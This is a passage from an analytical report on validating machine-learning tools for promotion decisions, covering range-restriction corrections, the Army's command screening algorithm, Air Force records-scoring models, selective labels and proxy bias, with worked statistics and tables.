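All of these inputs are plausible. The average of two managers' ratings would have a reliability of 0.73, and 0.46 is an earlier estimate for managerial jobs that Sackett and colleagues cited in 2023. Choosing the lowest reliability produces the largest correction, so it isn't the cautious choice people sometimes assume it is.

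The ratio of 0.46 assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the agency promoted the 74 highest scorers out of 400 on score alone. Sackett and colleagues warn against this calculation because employers almost never select on one score alone. In the sealed study, the board decided without seeing the score at all. The formula above doesn't strictly fit that case either, and the better alternatives need more information, such as the correlation between the board's own ranking and the tool's scores. An agency can calculate that correlation if it asks its board to record a ranking of all the candidates.

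### The dispute over corrections

For a generation, corrections like these shaped what employers believed about selection. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of 85 years of research on hiring methods in which every figure was corrected. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that many of the corrections had been too large.

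Researchers pooling studies seldom knew the ratio u for each one, so they averaged it over the few that reported it and wrongly applied that average to all of them. The studies that reported u were generally predictive ones, where the employer had often used the test to choose people, which narrowed the range of scores a good deal. In most of the other studies, the employer had hired people by some other method, so the range had probably narrowed very little. The revised figures are mostly lower.

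| Selection procedure | 1998 figure | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical data with weights set by statistics | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

These are mainly hiring results, but two rows are relevant to promotion tools. Biographical data with statistical weights is the older method most similar to a model that reads personnel records, and it predicted performance well. Years of experience, which any personnel system can supply, barely predicts performance by itself. Validity also varies widely around these averages. For structured interviews, it should fall between 0.18 and 0.66 in 80 percent of settings.

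Critics objected that Sackett and colleagues now corrected too little for range restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, pointed out that not knowing the ratio doesn't make it 1. They cited average ratios of around 0.70 for cognitive ability tests and 0.90 for personality measures, and recommended estimating an unknown ratio from national data on applicants, adjusted downward. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argued that the conditions for serious restriction, such as hiring fewer than a third of applicants, are not unusual. By contrast, Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, called the use of corrected figures for selection "a dubious practice".

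Oh, Mendoza and Le quoted a 1984 review as reporting that concurrent and predictive studies give roughly equal correlations, which would suggest equal range restriction. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues quoted the rest of the sentence, which reported lower correlations where the employer had used the test to select. For cognitive ability tests, the averages were 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 in those where the employer used it. This supports Sackett's side on the main point, although the differences are modest.

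The choice of range restriction ratio can matter as much as the choice of method. Hunter estimated a ratio of 0.67 for a large set of studies of the US government's General Aptitude Test Battery. Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.86, based on a later reading of the original reports. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attributed overcorrection for cognitive ability tests to researchers using national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants.

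An agency validating a promotion tool can avoid most of this argument, because it has scored all 400 candidates and can calculate the ratio directly. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues endorse correction when the necessary information exists. Their argument for skipping it also depends on the new procedure being fairly different from the old one. With 74 promotions from 400 candidates, a ratio of 0.70 implies that the tool's scores correlate about 0.80 with the board's ranking. If the correlation were only 0.50, the ratio would be about 0.90 and the correction would hardly matter. Scores from two different kinds of test seldom correlate as highly as 0.80, but a model trained to imitate past boards could easily produce scores that correlate that highly with the board's ranking.

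### Comparing the tool with the board

A correlation of 0.36 is worth having if the alternative is a lottery. The agency's actual alternative is its board, so it needs to know what the tool adds to the board's judgment. Psychologists call this incremental validity, and with two predictors the combined correlation R comes from

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the board's ranking and the tool's score with performance, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the board's ranking has a corrected correlation of 0.45 with performance, the tool's 0.36, and the two correlate 0.80. R then comes out at exactly 0.45. The tool predicts performance only because it agrees with the board, and adding it to the process improves nothing except speed. A tool with the same 0.36 that correlated only 0.30 with the board would raise the combined figure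 to 0.51.

When an agency promotes the top 74 of 400 candidates on a ranking, their average performance is above that of the average candidate. The difference in standard deviations is about 1.44 times the ranking's correlation with performance, which is 0.52 for the tool alone, 0.65 for the board and 0.73 for the board combined with the less similar tool.

Comparing raw correlations among the 74 people promoted is unfair to the board. The board chose those 74 using its own ranking, which removed most of the variation in that ranking and makes it look less predictive than it is. The sealed score's correlation is reduced less. A vendor could then truthfully announce that the tool predicted performance better than the board among the people promoted, even if the board was the better judge of all 400. The analyst should correct each correlation separately, using its own ratio.

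The existing procedure may also deserve less deference than it gets. Shafiq's insurance company, like others in the business, looked for several standard things on a résumé, including insurance experience. Agents with that experience reached the sales target 28.0 percent of the time, against 33.7 percent for agents without it. As with the promoted salespeople, the data cover only people who got the job, so they don't show that experience hurts, but they give no sign that requiring it would have helped the company.

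### What machine learning adds

Regression has been the standard way to combine test scores for decades, so a developer who proposes something more elaborate should show what it adds. *A simulation of the impacts of machine learning* (Landers, Auer and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1.2 billion participants in validation studies, across 31,752 combinations of test batteries and scoring decisions. It compared machine learning with regression on simulated people whose data had not been used to build the models. When the inputs were total scores on established tests, machine learning predicted better on average only if the study had fewer than about three people per test. Its most consistent advantage was that it could drop some tests, which saves candidates' time but does not improve prediction.

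That fits what Allen and colleagues found. They trained on about 141 people with 20 scales, or about seven people per scale, and regression predicted overall performance as well as any other method. Ridge regression, a variant that keeps the weights small, predicted the quality of employees' messages to customers better than the traditional score did. *Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression* (2022), a University of Maryland dissertation, reported that machine learning and regression had equivalent validity in three studies. Two predicted misconduct and similar behavior among military cadets and midshipmen, and the third predicted employees' performance ratings.

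Machine learning does better with data that is more detailed or less structured than total test scores. Landers and colleagues also simulated models that used the answers to individual test questions, and several methods consistently beat regression. They suggested that machine learning's potential lies in text, audio, video and similar data. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (2023), by Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, describes six projects in working selection systems. Models scored candidates' written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as human judges, and often improved validity.

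The caseworker's file also contains text, but it is her supervisor's account of a different job, so even a model that read it perfectly would recover only the supervisor's opinion. The sample size is also less favorable, because a language model can turn each file into hundreds of inputs, and 74 promotions would then provide far fewer than three people per input. Machine learning should beat regression at that ratio, but regression would perform so badly that beating it would prove little.

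Shafiq's 2026 study points in a similar direction. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Résumé keywords scored 0.558, a personality test 0.647, and the test combined with the other data 0.735. But only 229 agents had both taken the personality test and worked long enough to be included, and they had taken it because their managers chose to participate. Most of the gain seems to have come from adding a new kind of information about the agents, not from a better way of combining the old kind.

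All of this evidence comes from hiring, simulations or people still in the same job. It gives an agency reason to ask the developer for a plain regression on the same data, tested on the same held-out people. If the regression predicts performance equally well, the agency should prefer it, since officials can read its weights.

### The Army's study of its cadets

The US Army has carried out a large study of this kind, using conventional statistics, on cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at universities. The Army ranks each year's cadets on an order of merit list built from about 20 items, including grades, fitness tests and professors' ratings of leadership potential. A cadet's rank helps determine whether the Army offers them a place on active duty and which branch they join.

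In *Cadet Training and Personality Metrics Longitudinally Predict Officer In-unit Performance*, Legree, Purl and colleagues (2019) tested whether the order of merit list predicts how well officers perform on the job. They collected confidential supervisor ratings of 1,068 lieutenants and captains, on average 4.3 years after commissioning. Supervisors rated the officers in eight areas taken from a job analysis, including tactical duties and public speaking. The order of merit score correlated 0.31 with the average rating. The leadership component alone correlated 0.25, and the academic component 0.05.

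The correlation of 0.37 in the report's subtitle comes from adding a personality questionnaire to the order of merit scores. Only 533 officers had complete data, and the model had 21 predictors, so some of the fit was due to chance. After the standard adjustment for the number of predictors, the correlation falls to about 0.32. The order of merit score alone had a correlation of 0.24 in the same officers, so the gain over the existing procedure was about 0.08.

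A larger follow-up, *Investigating Army Officer Classification* (Ford, Russell and colleagues, 2021), found a smaller gain. It analyzed 1,940 officers with ratings from two to eight years after the cadet data. The cadet scores and a measure of college quality together reached 0.26, and adding questionnaires on personality, work values and leadership knowledge raised this to 0.30. After an adjustment to estimate how the models would do on new officers, the figures were 0.25 and 0.28. Bayesian model averaging, which blends the forecasts of many possible regressions, did no better than a single regression.

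In fiscal 2017 the Army based half of the order of merit score on academic results and 35 percent on leadership. In the follow-up, though, leadership correlated 0.22 with later performance and academic results 0.13. The Army could improve its forecasts a little by changing those weights, without buying new software.

The study is a good model because the researchers collected their own ratings for research, years later and in a different job from the one the cadets had trained in. But it did not include officers who had left the Army, and the others had to agree to take part. Scores also varied less among serving officers than among cadets, because a high place on the list led to active duty and critical posts. Legree and colleagues therefore regard their correlations as lower bounds.

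### When an agency is too small for a study

An agency that promotes 12 team leaders a year would need about 16 years to reach 194 promotions. It can get there sooner by pooling results with other agencies that have similar posts, which the Uniform Guidelines encouraged. Each agency would use the same version of the tool, the same rating form and the same waiting period, and calculate its own correlation so that a lenient agency's ratings don't mix with a strict one's. Four agencies with 60 promotions each and an average correlation of 0.20 would have a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.32, while a single agency with 60 promotions and a correlation of 0.20 could not rule out zero.

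Pooling works only if the jobs are alike. In the Army's follow-up, the 17 officer branches were too small to analyze separately (Cyber had only 15 officers with usable data), so Ford and colleagues grouped them into seven clusters. The adjusted correlation was 0.46 for military intelligence but 0.03 for infantry, armor and aviation together, although that cluster had more officers. The overall correlation of 0.28 described neither group well. Pooled studies should report each job's result alongside the average, even when the separate results are imprecise.

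A small agency can also use evidence from a larger agency that has validated the same tool for a similar post. A job analysis of both posts can show whether the work is similar as well as the title. Sackett and colleagues treat research averages as a guide to which procedures are likely to work, not as an estimate for any particular employer. They suggest looking for individual studies in similar settings.

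The agency can then combine outside evidence with its own, weighting each by its precision. Suppose comparable studies average 0.25 and vary between settings by a standard deviation of about 0.10, and the agency's own 74 promotions gave 0.20. The combined estimate is about 0.23, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.37. More than half the weight in that estimate comes from employees elsewhere, so its accuracy depends on how well their jobs match the agency's. The estimate also can't be treated as a measure of the software's general quality, because a model that another agency trained on its own evaluations may depend on forms and phrases that this agency has never used.

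The agency doesn't need to correlate work sample scores with job performance, so it could use the caseload exercise and the conversation with an actor even for a single vacancy. Work samples have a revised average validity of 0.33. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate for assessment centers, where trained observers score candidates on several such exercises, from 0.29 to 0.33. An earlier review found that assessment centers predicted better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers. Candidates who have already stood in for an absent team leader will have an advantage, so the agency should offer everyone some practice first.

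## Training a model on past promotion decisions

The agency's study yields at most 74 performance ratings per promotion round, and they arrive a year later. The same round yields 400 board decisions on the day the board finishes. A developer who needs thousands of examples will usually train the model on the board's decisions, as the developers of the best-documented military tools did.

A model trained on past promotion decisions predicts what a promotion board would decide about a candidate's file. When its developers test it on files left out of the training data, the accuracy they report is the rate at which the model agrees with the board. That figure doesn't measure how the chosen people performed afterwards.

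A percentage can overstate how closely a model agrees with the board. The agency's board promotes 74 of 400 candidates, so a program that recommended nobody would agree with it on 326 files, or 81.5 percent. A tool that recommended 74 people and agreed with the board on 94 percent of files would still differ on 24 of them. In twelve of those files, the tool would leave out someone the board promoted, which is about one in six of the board's promotions.

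### The Army's command screening model

The US Army's model for screening future battalion commanders is the most fully described of these tools. Officers who want to command a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, attend a four-day assessment at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The Army invites about 800 officers to compete for roughly 400 commands and other key posts, according to its *BCAP opportunity for command self improvement*.

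Until 2023, a board of senior officers read every file, and its scores determined who was invited to the assessment. *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections* (Pilgrim, 2023) quotes the program's director, Col. Bob O'Brien, as saying that board members spent "about two minutes or less" on each file. The assessment ended with another panel, and a senior personnel official asked the Army's Human Resources Command for a way to avoid running two boards.

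The command started with dry runs. Potomac Officers Club, a membership organization for government contractors, reported that the first model was trained on about 140,000 evaluations. The command planned to have it rank about 1,800 records while an ordinary board judged candidates.

DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations for battalion commander* describes the version the Army put into use in 2023. Tom Malejko, then a major, trained a random forest on about 300,000 past evaluations. From each evaluation, the model used the senior rater's narrative, which was a few hundred characters long, and the boxes that the senior rater and the rater had each ticked to compare the officer with others. Senior raters could put no more than 49 percent of officers in the top box. Malejko chose a random forest because it was almost as accurate as more complex models and his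 team could see why it gave a particular score.

The model scored 96.4 percent of evaluations within half a point of a human score. How impressive that is depends on how much the human scores varied, which DefenseScoop did not report. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores would be about 0.97 if the human scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 0.88 if it was 0.5 points. If it was 0.24 points, a program that gave every evaluation the average score would do just as well.

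Malejko's team ran the algorithm on a Thursday night, checked the list with the Army's branches the next morning and had it approved by about two in the afternoon. The old process had taken up to eight weeks. Leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions. Pilgrim reported that officers the algorithm had passed over could get in with the endorsement of a three-star general, and that 18 did. Some of them may be among the substitutions. O'Brien took the small number of changes as a sign that the candidate pool was "pretty accurate".

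The count is some evidence, since generals had a reason to speak up for good officers. But an officer whom no general knew had little chance of an endorsement, and the count omits invited officers who were worse than someone left out. It also measures agreement with another set of senior officers.

O'Brien and Malejko gave different accounts of what information the model used. O'Brien said it used the same information as the board, apart from the official photograph, and the board's file included a page on past posts and deployments. Malejko said his team removed everything except the three evaluation items. If Malejko's description is right, the model predicted how people score evaluations, which is a narrower task than judging a career.

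His team left race, gender and branch out of the training data but kept them to check the results. Col. Kristin Saling, who led the project, said the files of women and minority officers had scored lower than those of white men. She pointed to the number of white men in armor and infantry and in prestigious commands, and said the Army didn't yet have enough information to explain the difference. The model's agreement with human scorers doesn't help explain it either, because agreement would be just as high whether the gap came from unequal assignments, biased raters or real differences in performance.

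Neither account reports how the invited officers did in command.

### From officers to sergeants

The pilot for sergeants' boards that the Army announced in October 2025 is part of a broader effort called Comprehensive Board Reform and Analysis, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Rampy, the head of Human Resources Command, said the officer algorithm had improved with yearly retraining. It had wrongly excluded more than 30 officers in one year, partly because of the wording of some branches' evaluations, but now wrongly excluded fewer than five a year. These counts include only the errors that someone noticed.

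A general may know a promising lieutenant colonel by name but will rarely know a particular staff sergeant, so mistakes about sergeants are less likely to be noticed. An officer who passed the screen also faced four days of tests and interviews, which could reveal things the file did not, but a sergeant who passes goes to a board that reads the same records the software has already scored.

Malejko told Task & Purpose that the aim was to use computers for "more discrete" criteria and save human judgment for the competitive candidates. Deciding who is competitive means predicting the board's decision. The Army can check these predictions by mixing a random sample of the files the software rejected into those a board reviews, without telling the board which they are. If the board rejects nearly all of them, the software is saving time and rarely changing the result.

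### Two Air Force models

RAND's work for the Air Force shows how board decisions can become training data almost by default. Schulker, Lim and colleagues wrote in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (2021) that a scoring system would need a large sample of officers' performance narratives, labeled to show which ones indicated the best job performance. The labels for the Personnel Records Scoring System, which RAND published in 2024, came from boards. The researchers trained models on performance reports to predict promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and to predict the scores given by the board that picks officers for further military education.

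Simple models based on whether key terms appeared in a record did about as well as deep learning, and expert raters recognized the phrases that mattered most. In Air Force reports, raters signal their opinions with a limited set of familiar phrases. A model can learn these signals quickly, as a new board member does, without learning whether the rater was right.

*Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers* (Hyde, Lim and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to senior enlisted airmen. The best models combined the text with administrative data, and the researchers reported higher accuracy than before, measured by stricter standards. They recommended that the Air Force put the system into operation and described it as an "objective benchmark" for comparing the decisions of raters and development teams. It is objective in that the same record always gets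 the same score. But the benchmark is based on earlier decisions of the same kind, so when a team's decision differs from it, either the team or the earlier decision-makers may have been wrong.

In the 2023 article *Deep Neural Networks*, two Air Force officers, Newton and Masaitis, tried a similar idea on the special operations command's board for squadron leaders. About 15 colonels and generals score every record from 6 to 10. If two members differ by two points or more, they discuss the record and adjust their scores, and the board then ranks officers by their average. Newton and Masaitis trained a neural network on three-quarters of the 332 flying officers from the 2020 round. Its inputs were 75 items from a career database, such as aircraft flown and schooling, with no text from evaluations.

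On the other 83 records, the network's scores were off by 0.145 points on average and by 0.666 at worst. The command wanted 160 candidates, so the network's 160 highest-scoring officers counted as its recommendations. The network and the board agreed on 78 of the 83 officers, or 94 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 87 to 97 percent. That is well above the 52 percent that a program recommending everyone would have achieved. All five disagreements were officers the board had chosen and the network left out, so the network missed more than a tenth of the board's 43 choices in the test group.

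Every record came from the same board in the same year, so the test doesn't show how well the network would match the decisions of next year's board. The authors suggested training on earlier years and testing on the current one. They also removed special tactics officers, who have a different career path, because including them increased the error.

Newton and Masaitis also found that Air Force Academy graduates scored slightly better on average than officers who trained at other universities, and that AC-130 gunship crews scored worse than other communities. They noted that neither factor necessarily indicates performance. Both patterns were present in the board's scores, so a network that copies those scores accurately will copy the patterns too.

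### How much validity a model can inherit

Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.90 with a board's scores, and the board's scores correlate 0.30 with performance in the higher job. People often assume that the model must then predict performance about as well as the board does. The possible range is much wider:

r(model, performance) = r(model, board) × r(board, performance) + c × √(1 − r(model, board)²) × √(1 − r(board, performance)²)

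The first part is the validity the model gets by agreeing with the board, 0.90 × 0.30, or 0.27. The second part concerns the model's disagreements with the board. The number c is the partial correlation between the model's scores and performance, meaning their correlation after everything the board's scores can explain is removed from both. It can be anything from −1 to 1, and the model's accuracy figure contains no information about it.

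The two square roots are 0.436 and 0.954, and their product is 0.416. The model's correlation with performance could therefore be anywhere from 0.27 − 0.416 to 0.27 + 0.416, or about −0.15 to 0.69. If the model predicts performance only through the board's judgment, c is 0 and the correlation is 0.27.

The extremes are unlikely. For the model to be useless, c would have to be about −0.65, meaning that the model was usually wrong when it disagreed with the board. To beat the board, the model needs a c above only about 0.07. The table shows the model's correlation with performance for boards of different quality, assuming that the model and the board correlate 0.90.

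| Board's correlation with performance | Lowest possible | c = −0.2 | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.44 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | −0.34 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

For moderate values of c, the quality of the board matters far more than anything the developer can do. Raising the model's correlation with the board from 0.90 to 0.95 would add only 0.015 to the 0.27. An agency that wants to know how useful its tool is should spend its money on measuring how well the board's scores predict performance.

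Some leaders already doubt their services' past choices. When David Wolfe, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, described the service's experiment with promotion boards, he also said it did "replacement management" and often failed to put the right person in the right place, Military Times reported. He was talking about matching people to jobs, and software that learned from those matches would repeat the same mistakes.

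The calculation assumes that the board's output is a continuous score, such as the average of 15 members' marks. Yes-or-no decisions need different handling because they limit how high the correlation can be. When a board promotes 74 of 400 people, a bell-shaped score that ranked all the candidates exactly as the board did would correlate only about 0.69 with the yes-or-no record. All three correlations also have to describe the same group of people. If the agency knows the board's validity only among the people the board promoted, it first has to correct that figure for range restriction.

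### The case for imitation

A board member who reads hundreds of files at two minutes each will get tired and may score the same evaluation differently on different days. A model gives it the same score every time. Saling said that her team examined the evaluations on which the model and the human scorers differed most. In some of them a reviewer had missed something or scored too harshly, and the team thought the model's score was fairer. That opinion is plausible, but the team had no independent measure of fairness to test it.

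Older evidence shows that a formula built to copy a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinicians who had used personality test profiles to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a simple formula to predict each clinician's judgments. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the clinicians' judgments correlated 0.28 on average with the patients' actual diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31. The formulas did better because they applied each clinician's general policy without the day-to-day inconsistency.

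A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46 on new patients. Imitating a judge removes random error but keeps the judge's consistent mistakes, so it recovered only a small part of the available improvement. A promotion board averages the scores of several members, so it has less random error to remove than a single clinician.

Saving time is also useful, because it gave the Army's senior officers weeks they could spend on the four-day assessment, which collects new information about candidates. An agency that claims only to reach its board's usual result faster needs to show only that the tool agrees with the board. It needs performance data if it claims that the tool finds better leaders, or if it uses the scores in a way the board never did, such as ranking people ten years before they could hold the post.

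An agency can also use a model that imitates its promotion board to examine the board's decisions. The command may not have known that gunship crews did worse until Newton and Masaitis analyzed the scores. It could now check whether those crews really perform worse as squadron commanders.

### People the board passed over

An agency might respond by training its model on performance instead of decisions, but performance in the higher job is known only for those who were promoted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases him.

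Outcomes are known only for people who were promoted, which can bias a model as well as shrink its sample. Suppose that earlier boards promoted 60 of 100 caseworkers with strong evaluations and 10 of 100 with weak ones. They chose those 10 because members happened to know how well each had stood in for an absent team leader, which no file recorded. Of those promoted, 45 of the 60 (75%) and 8 of the 10 (80%) do well, so a model trained on these outcomes will rate weak evaluations slightly above strong ones. If the agency follows the model and promotes more people with weak evaluations, it will promote people who never stood in for anyone. Perhaps only a third of them would succeed, and nobody could have learned this from the training data.

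Using board decisions as training labels seems to avoid this problem because every candidate has a decision, but it does so by treating everyone the board turned down as a worse candidate, whether or not they were.

Using the model changes the data for training the next version. When the Army introduced its algorithm in 2023, it moved the board to the end of the process and renamed it the Job Performance Panel. Pilgrim reported that only officers who had passed the assessment would go before it. An officer the algorithm left out would therefore get no panel score. Malejko planned to retrain the model every year on the latest evaluations. Unless the Army has people score some of the excluded officers' files separately, the panel can't supply the examples needed to correct the model's mistakes about those officers.

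The model's recommendations also affect careers. An officer who gets an invitation may go on to command a battalion, and that command will appear in the officer's next evaluations. After ten years, the officers the model favored will have the strongest files, so a new model trained on those files will rate the old model's choices highly. RAND's *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* cites settings outside defense where decisions aided by machine learning had perpetuated or worsened inequities.

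### The assessment center objection

Psychologists had a version of this argument long before machine learning. By the 1970s, assessment centers had a good reputation, partly because people who scored well in them tended to advance. Klimoski and Strickland (1977), in *Assessment Centers: Valid or Merely Prescient*, objected that many studies of assessment centers had used promotions and salary growth as their outcomes. Assessors who knew an organization might recognize the kind of person it tended to promote. Their scores would then predict careers accurately even if the organization promoted the wrong people.

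The objection holds even when the scores are kept secret. AT&T, the American telephone company, began a study in 1956 and withheld the scores from the managers who made promotions, so high scores couldn't have caused the promotions. But the main outcome was still the level of management each person reached, which depended on the company's preferences as well as the person's ability.

Later evidence only partly supports the objection. *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) found that assessment center ratings had a corrected average correlation of 0.53 with ratings of a person's potential but 0.36 with job performance, as one would expect if assessors were good at anticipating other people's opinions. But the correlation with career advancement was also 0.36, so assessment centers predicted promotions no better than they predicted performance.

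Bronkhorst and Becker (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*, tested whether a model could replace the human assessors who mark written answers in leadership simulations. According to Dolan (2026), in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*, the answers came from 15,411 people who had applied for leadership roles at 283 companies between 2012 and 2021. Each wrote about 2,200 words in response to about 20 business scenarios. Software grouped the 33 million words into 38 themes, which psychologists interpreted as competencies such as strategic thinking. Experts then labeled examples of each competency so that the model could find it in new answers.

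In a new sample of 1,168 applicants, the model's scores correlated 0.63 with those of three experienced assessors, and the highest agreement in any sample was 0.73. This is again agreement with human judges, but it has a better basis than agreement with a promotion board because the candidates had done something that resembles a leader's work and the assessors had read the results.

Bronkhorst and Becker also reported correlations of 0.51 to 0.54 with a real-world outcome, well above the average of about 0.3 found in recent research on assessment centers. Dolan describes that outcome as career progression, so the 1977 objection applies in full. The correlations don't prove that the model finds good leaders, though a personnel office could easily read them that way. People who write clearly and confidently about business problems may lead better, or they may impress the executives who hand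 out promotions. Neither a correlation with career progression nor the similarity between the model's scores and human assessors' scores can show which explanation is right.

One sample was also small, with 80 leaders from a manufacturing company. At that size, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.66. Bronkhorst works for a firm that sells assessments. The firm's obvious next step would be to collect confidential ratings from the leaders' current staff and managers and repeat the comparison.

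### Getting evidence that boards did not produce

The simplest remedy is to check whether the board's decisions predict later performance. Army researchers had used cadets' merit scores as an outcome for validating other measures, so it was important to know whether the scores themselves predicted anything. Legree and colleagues compared the scores with confidential ratings of the same people as officers years later. With the resulting correlation, researchers can roughly estimate how well a measure predicts performance from how closely it agrees with the merit list, and the same calculation works for a board.

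*Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the Air Force collect a new label by recording how satisfied units are with the performance of the officers assigned to them. Satisfaction is one person's opinion and has the usual faults of a supervisor's rating, but it concerns the new job and usually comes from someone who did not write the officer's old file. The Army could also use its four-day assessment to check whether officers with higher algorithm scores do better on the parts that don't depend on the file.

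These labels still cover only the people who got through. The Army's endorsed officers give some evidence about the others, because they attended even though the algorithm had left them out. If they did as well as the officers just above the cut-off, the algorithm was probably excluding good candidates. But there were only 18 of them, and a general picked each one, so they were likely better than the average officer left out.

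An agency can get cleaner evidence by leaving a few promotions to chance. For example, its board could rank all 400 candidates, promote the top 60 as usual, and fill the other 14 posts by lottery from the 30 people ranked 61 to 90, who are close in merit as far as the board can tell. If the board's ranking correlates 0.45 with performance, the lottery lowers the expected performance of the 74 new team leaders by less than one hundredth of a standard deviation. But it lets the agency see how people the board would have turned down perform, when chance, rather than a manager's friendship or a hidden strength, decided which of them were promoted.

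After five rounds the agency would have 70 such people, still a small sample. The lottery also provides no information about the candidate ranked 300th. Some of the 16 who lose each draw will resent it, so the agency should announce the rule before anyone applies. Where a lottery for permanent posts is unacceptable, the agency could pick a qualified volunteer at random to fill in whenever a team leader goes on leave. A few months of acting service is a short trial, but it provides performance data on people who might never get the permanent job.

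A change in the number of vacancies can sometimes provide some of the same evidence without a lottery. If the agency promotes 74 people one year and 110 the next, the performance of the extra 36 shows how lower-ranked candidates do after promotion, as long as the job and the two groups of candidates are much the same.

An ordinary model recommends the people with the highest predicted outcomes. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) presents an algorithm that also adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that it gathers new information. Suppose the agency's model predicts a rating of 3.8 for one caseworker, give or take 0.1, because it has seen many files like hers. It predicts 3.6, give or take 0.4, for a colleague from an unusual unit. Adding the margin to each prediction gives 3.9 and 4.0, so the colleague ranks higher. If he is promoted, the prediction for people like him rises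 if he does well and falls if he does badly. Either way, the margin narrows, and the next candidate from that unit gets a smaller bonus.

The researchers tested this on applicants for professional jobs at a large American company, so the evidence is from hiring. The exploring algorithm chose more interviewees who went on to be hired than the company's own screening did, and a more diverse group. A conventional model also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Both models were judged by whether applicants received and accepted an offer. Making an offer is another decision by the employer, so an agency that copied the method would need to measure job performance instead.

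An algorithm also has much less data to learn from in promotion than in résumé screening, because the agency fills only 74 posts a round and waits a year for each rating. Mistakes matter more too, since a poor team leader does more harm than a wasted interview. Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, advised the Air Force to begin with limited uses, expand their scope and consequences gradually, and publish acceptable limits on safety criteria for different uses. For a promotion tool, such a limit could be a minimum correlation between its scores and performance in the higher job, set before the scores affect anyone's career. RAND's companion volume, *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management*, tried out a safety framework on models of promotion and education boards.

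## Checking whether the inputs are proxies

Even a model trained on real performance ratings can rely on proxies, which are features that predict past decisions or ratings because they stand in for something other than ability to do the job. Suppose the agency trains its tool on confidential ratings of past team leaders. If one eloquent supervisor's staff happened to do well, the tool may learn to score her phrasing highly, and it will then favor whoever works for her next.

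### Where proxies come from

People whose careers depend on written evaluations have long complained about the effect of the evaluator's writing skill. Blaser (2023), drawing on three decades as an American diplomat, argued in *How to Use Artificial Intelligence in Diplomacy* that Foreign Service promotions often depend on the supervisor's writing, and that someone can easily miss a promotion because their boss writes badly. That is one person's opinion, but some of the 31 active duty officers whom GAO interviewed about military evaluations also said that misused or overused narrative could hide how an officer was doing. The 19 promotion board members in the same review thought the reports gave them enough information, but they would have had trouble noticing the problem because they saw only the descriptions.

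Past postings are harder to judge. A year in the director's office may teach a caseworker a great deal, but it also brings her into contact with people who later sit on boards, so it could predict promotion even if she learned nothing there. Length of service predicts promotion wherever boards expect people to wait their turn, although in the hiring research years of experience had a revised correlation of only 0.07 with performance.

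A career gap can be due to a child, an illness or a spell with another employer. *BiasLab* (2026) measured language models' bias on six workplace topics in 12 languages. Employment gaps were one of the two topics on which the models were furthest from neutral, and they leaned the same way in every language. So a language model's assessment of a personnel file may be biased about gaps, regardless of how the agency's past boards viewed them.

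### Why deleting race and sex is not enough

Developers often remove race and sex from the data and call the model blind. An example shows why this fails. Say that over many rounds the agency's boards promoted 20 percent of candidates from group A and 14 percent from group B, and that nothing but group affected a candidate's chances. Most of group B works in the Harbor office. In every office, 40 percent of group B and 10 percent of group A have worked part-time. The developers delete the group field and train a model on the remaining data.

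| Candidates | Group A | Group B | Promotion rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other offices | 270 | 30 | 19.4% |
| Harbor office | 30 | 70 | 15.8% |
| Harbor office, has worked part-time | 3 | 28 | 14.6% |

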